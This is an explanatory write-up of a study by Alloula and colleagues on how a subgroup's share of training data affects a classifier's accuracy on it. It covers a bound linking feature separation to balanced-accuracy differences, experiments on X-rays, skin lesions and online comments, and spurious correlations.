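Alloula and colleagues use coloured handwritten digits, MIMIC chest X-rays, skin lesions from HAM10000 and online comments from CivilComments. For each dataset, they train a network on a random part of the data, freeze its features, and retrain the last layer on datasets of equal size in which one subgroup's share takes eleven values from 0 to 100%. They run each setting nine times, once for each combination of three networks and three data splits. They measure a subgroup's sensitivity as the slope of its loss against its share, so a negative slope means that a larger share helps that subgroup.

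According to three common explanations, a subgroup should benefit most if it was rare in the original training data, if the model was inaccurate on it, or if its classes were unbalanced. On skin lesions, none of these properties had a correlation with the slope above about 0.1 in magnitude. On X-rays, only accuracy had a significant correlation (0.52). On comments, the correlations were 0.93 for accuracy and −0.95 for class imbalance, but the twelve subgroups come from only six attributes, so they are not independent observations. The three explanations therefore fail as general rules, though two may be useful for particular datasets.

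### A bound for two classifiers on the same features

The alternative explanation is that a subgroup needs its own data when the network represents it differently from other examples of the same class. A theorem supports one direction of this idea. Suppose the features of two subgroups are within total variation distance ε of each other in each class. For any two classifiers h and h′ on these features,

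|acc(h, a) − acc(h′, a)| ≤ 2ε + |acc(h) − acc(h′)|,

where acc(h, a) is the accuracy of h in subgroup a and acc(h) is its accuracy in both subgroups together. (The first version of the paper had 4ε.) Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

For the proof, let C be the set of feature vectors that h assigns to class y, and let q be the share of subgroup a among test examples of that class. The class is a mixture of its two subgroups, so

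P(Φ ∈ C | y) = q P(Φ ∈ C | y, a) + (1 − q) P(Φ ∈ C | y, a′).

Subtracting this from P(Φ ∈ C | y, a) leaves (1 − q) times the difference between the subgroups, which is at most ε by the basic accuracy bound. Averaging over the two classes shows that the accuracy of h in subgroup a, acc(h, a), is within ε of its overall accuracy, acc(h). The same is true of h′. By the triangle inequality, acc(h, a) and acc(h′, a) therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between acc(h) and acc(h′).

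If ε is 0.05 and the two classifiers have overall accuracies of 80% and 79%, their accuracies in a subgroup can differ by at most 11 points. The factor 1 − q makes the bound tighter for common subgroups. When the subgroup makes up half of each class in the test data, 2ε becomes ε, and the bound in this example falls to 6 points.

The theorem would be false for ordinary accuracy. Suppose that two subgroups are equally large, that 10% of the first and 90% of the second are sick, and that the features are constant, so ε is zero. A classifier that calls everyone healthy is right for 90% of the first subgroup, and one that calls everyone sick is right for 10% of it. Both have an overall accuracy of 50%, so the bound would be zero even though their accuracies on the first subgroup differ by 80 percentage points. Both classifiers have a balanced accuracy of 50% in each subgroup, which is consistent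 with the theorem.

When ε is small, subgroup shares cannot have a large effect beyond any change in overall accuracy. In the experiments, the shares hardly affected overall accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.1 or 0.2 points on the three real datasets and 1.6 points on the digits. The theorem does not imply that shares matter when ε is large, so that part of the explanation depends on experiments.

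### Colour and digit size

In the digit experiment, a small network learns to tell even digits from odd ones. The digits have two attributes, colour (red or green) and value (low or high, split at 5). Both attributes split the data equally and have equal class shares, and the network starts with equal accuracy on their subgroups. The three common explanations therefore predict the same sensitivity for both.

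To tell even digits from odd ones, the network has to recognize the shape of each digit but can ignore its colour. Learning that 0, 2 and 4 are even does not teach it to classify an 8, but what it learns from red 8s also applies to green ones. The features of low and high digits were 0.17 apart, about twice the distance between those of red and green digits. When Alloula and colleagues reduced the share of low or high digits, accuracy on those digits fell sharply. Reducing the share of red or green digits barely changed accuracy on them, even when one colour was absent from the data used to retrain the last layer.

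### Results on X-rays, skin lesions and comments

On all three real datasets, subgroups with more widely separated features had significantly steeper loss slopes when Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The correlation was equally significant when they fine-tuned the whole network, and it persisted when they trained networks from scratch. Training from scratch produced slopes about ten times as steep as last-layer retraining did.

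The table shows selected slopes. Each slope is the fitted change as a subgroup's share rises from 0 to 100%. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Attribute | Loss, last layer | Loss, whole network | Accuracy, last layer | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: frontal or side view | −0.007 | −0.027 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | −0.011 | −0.026 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
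| X-rays: sex | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lesions: source of the image | −0.023 | −0.230 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Lesions: place on the body | −0.014 | −0.173 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Lesions: random split | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | −0.026 | −0.243 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Changing the data balance has only small effects on accuracy under last-layer retraining, which is the setting of the theorem. Increasing the share of comments that mention sexual orientation lowered the loss on those comments but did not change accuracy. The main correlations are for loss, although the theorem is about accuracy.

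When the whole network changes, its features could change too, so the theorem no longer applies directly. But separation stayed close to its original value at every share. Alloula and colleagues suggest that networks keep the subgroups apart because each subgroup needs different features. For instance, a disease looks different on frontal and side X-rays, so a network needs examples of both.

Lesion location on the body fits the explanation less well. The features of lesions from different locations were about as separated as those of a random split, yet the share of data from each location had a large effect when the whole network was fine-tuned. But the distance estimates for skin lesions are so noisy that they may hide a real separation.

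A finding of low sensitivity also applies only to the subgroups tested. Alloula and colleagues point out that even if the share of white patients doesn't matter, the shares of particular ethnic groups among the other patients might. In an earlier study, they found that results depend heavily on how one defines the subgroups, and that methods for reducing bias can do more harm than good with some groupings.

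### Why small samples look separated

To estimate the distance, Alloula and colleagues sort the values of each feature coordinate into 50 bins and compare the two subgroups' shares in every bin. They then average over the coordinates. Random differences between the bins always add to the estimate, so it is too high on average when the true distance is zero.

The skin-lesion test set has 1,000 images, of which 175 are malignant. If a feature's values were spread evenly over the 50 bins, the estimated distance between two random halves of the malignant images would average about 0.4, and between two random halves of the benign images about 0.2. In the experiment, every pair of subgroups in this dataset, including the random split, had a distance above 0.25, so the theorem's upper bound on the accuracy difference was more than 50 points. On the other datasets, the bound was mostly below 25 points.

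The same bias could strengthen the correlation on CivilComments. Comments that mention sexual orientation make up 3% of the data and those that mention race 9%, so sampling error should inflate their distances most. These two attributes also had the steepest slopes. The correlation held with two other distance measures, but those measures use the same small samples. Comparing each attribute with random splits of the same sizes would show how much of its distance comes from sampling error.

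Averaging over coordinates also creates an error in the opposite direction, so a low average does not guarantee a low ε. The theorem requires the distance between the joint distributions of all coordinates, which is at least as large as the distance in any single coordinate. In the earlier example of two features that have the same sign in one subgroup and opposite signs in the other, the distance is 0 in each coordinate, but the joint distance is 1.

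### Choosing what to balance

The measure could help developers decide which data to collect before fine-tuning a large pretrained model. Alloula and colleagues tested this with CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million radiology images. They used each model to compute features for MIMIC X-rays, then trained a new last layer on the features of 16,000 X-rays.

Both models separated subgroups most by imaging variables, such as view and scanner type, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. Sensitivity to subgroup shares largely followed this order, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.95. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing by view raised mean subgroup accuracy by just over 2 points for CheXagent with only a new last layer, and by just over 3 for RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. The gain of about 3 points that the paper quotes for CheXagent came from adjusting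 the model itself with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

These gains compare a 50/50 split with data from one subgroup only. If each subgroup's accuracy rose linearly with its share of the training data, at the same slope, one subgroup's gain would cancel the other's loss and the mean would be the same for any split. The gain must therefore come mostly from the steeper parts of the curves near the ends, which Rolf and colleagues also observed. In the earlier MIMIC experiments, the loss curves were about twice as steep at the extremes as over the full range. About 65% of MIMIC images are frontal, so moving from this mix to 50/50 would probably help much less.

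In the hospital study, Tan and colleagues measured the similarity of two hospitals by training a classifier to distinguish their patients within one ethnic group. This similarity did not predict whether adding data would help. The result doesn't conflict with that of Alloula and colleagues, because Tan and colleagues compare raw patient records between hospitals, while Alloula and colleagues compare learned features between subgroups of a class.

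Tan and colleagues found that the gap between a subgroup's predicted and actual rates of positive outcomes was a better predictor. Smaller gaps went with higher accuracy, but part of this relationship holds by definition because, as in Zhao and Gordon's proof, the gap cannot exceed the error rate.

### An attempt to reduce separation

The correlations do not show that separation causes sensitivity. To test whether it does, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty to the initial training on MIMIC for five attributes with high separation. The penalty was the squared distance between the subgroups' average features within each class, scaled by the features' covariance.

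| Training | Separation | Overall accuracy | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.995 | 79.4% | 0.010 |
| With penalty | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.000 |

The penalty reduced feature separation by about 13%, and subgroup accuracy no longer depended on subgroup share. But without the penalty, the slope was only 0.010, meaning that raising a subgroup's share from 0 to 100% improved its accuracy by 1 point. The penalty removed this small effect but lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points.

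The theorem cannot explain the change, because at a distance of 0.87 it still allows any difference in accuracy. The penalty may have damaged the features used to detect disease, which would leave less for subgroup-specific data to improve. Testing a second penalty that lowers accuracy by the same amount without reducing separation would help rule this out. Alloula and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the effect is so small that it only weakly supports a causal role for separation.

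### Changing the share or changing the correlation

These experiments change how common a subgroup is, whereas the danger in Waterbirds is a change in the correlation between background and bird. In the setting Alloula and colleagues describe for the theorem, P(Y) and P(Y | A) stay fixed while the subgroup shares change. With two subgroups, this is possible only if both have the same class shares, so there is no correlation between class and attribute to exploit. The experiments let P(Y) change, but they still do not vary the correlation within the subgroups.

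The two-feature example from last-layer retraining shows that a subgroup can be completely insensitive to its share of the data and still be vulnerable to a spurious correlation. One of the features records the background exactly, so the distance between backgrounds is 1 in each class. If both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, logistic regression ignores that feature whether 10% or 90% of the images show water. But when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, accuracy on misleading backgrounds was only 31.8%.

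The theorem covers both shifts because its proof does not use how the two classifiers were trained. So when ε is small, changing the correlation in the data for the last layer also cannot move a subgroup's balanced accuracy far from the overall balanced accuracy.

Adding data from a new source often changes both the subgroups' shares of the data and the correlation between subgroup and class. In one of Rolf and colleagues' experiments, 7,401 of the 16,965 skin-lesion images came from a study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out of training raised AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Including it made its kind of image more common in the training data, but also correlated the appearance of those images with the benign label.
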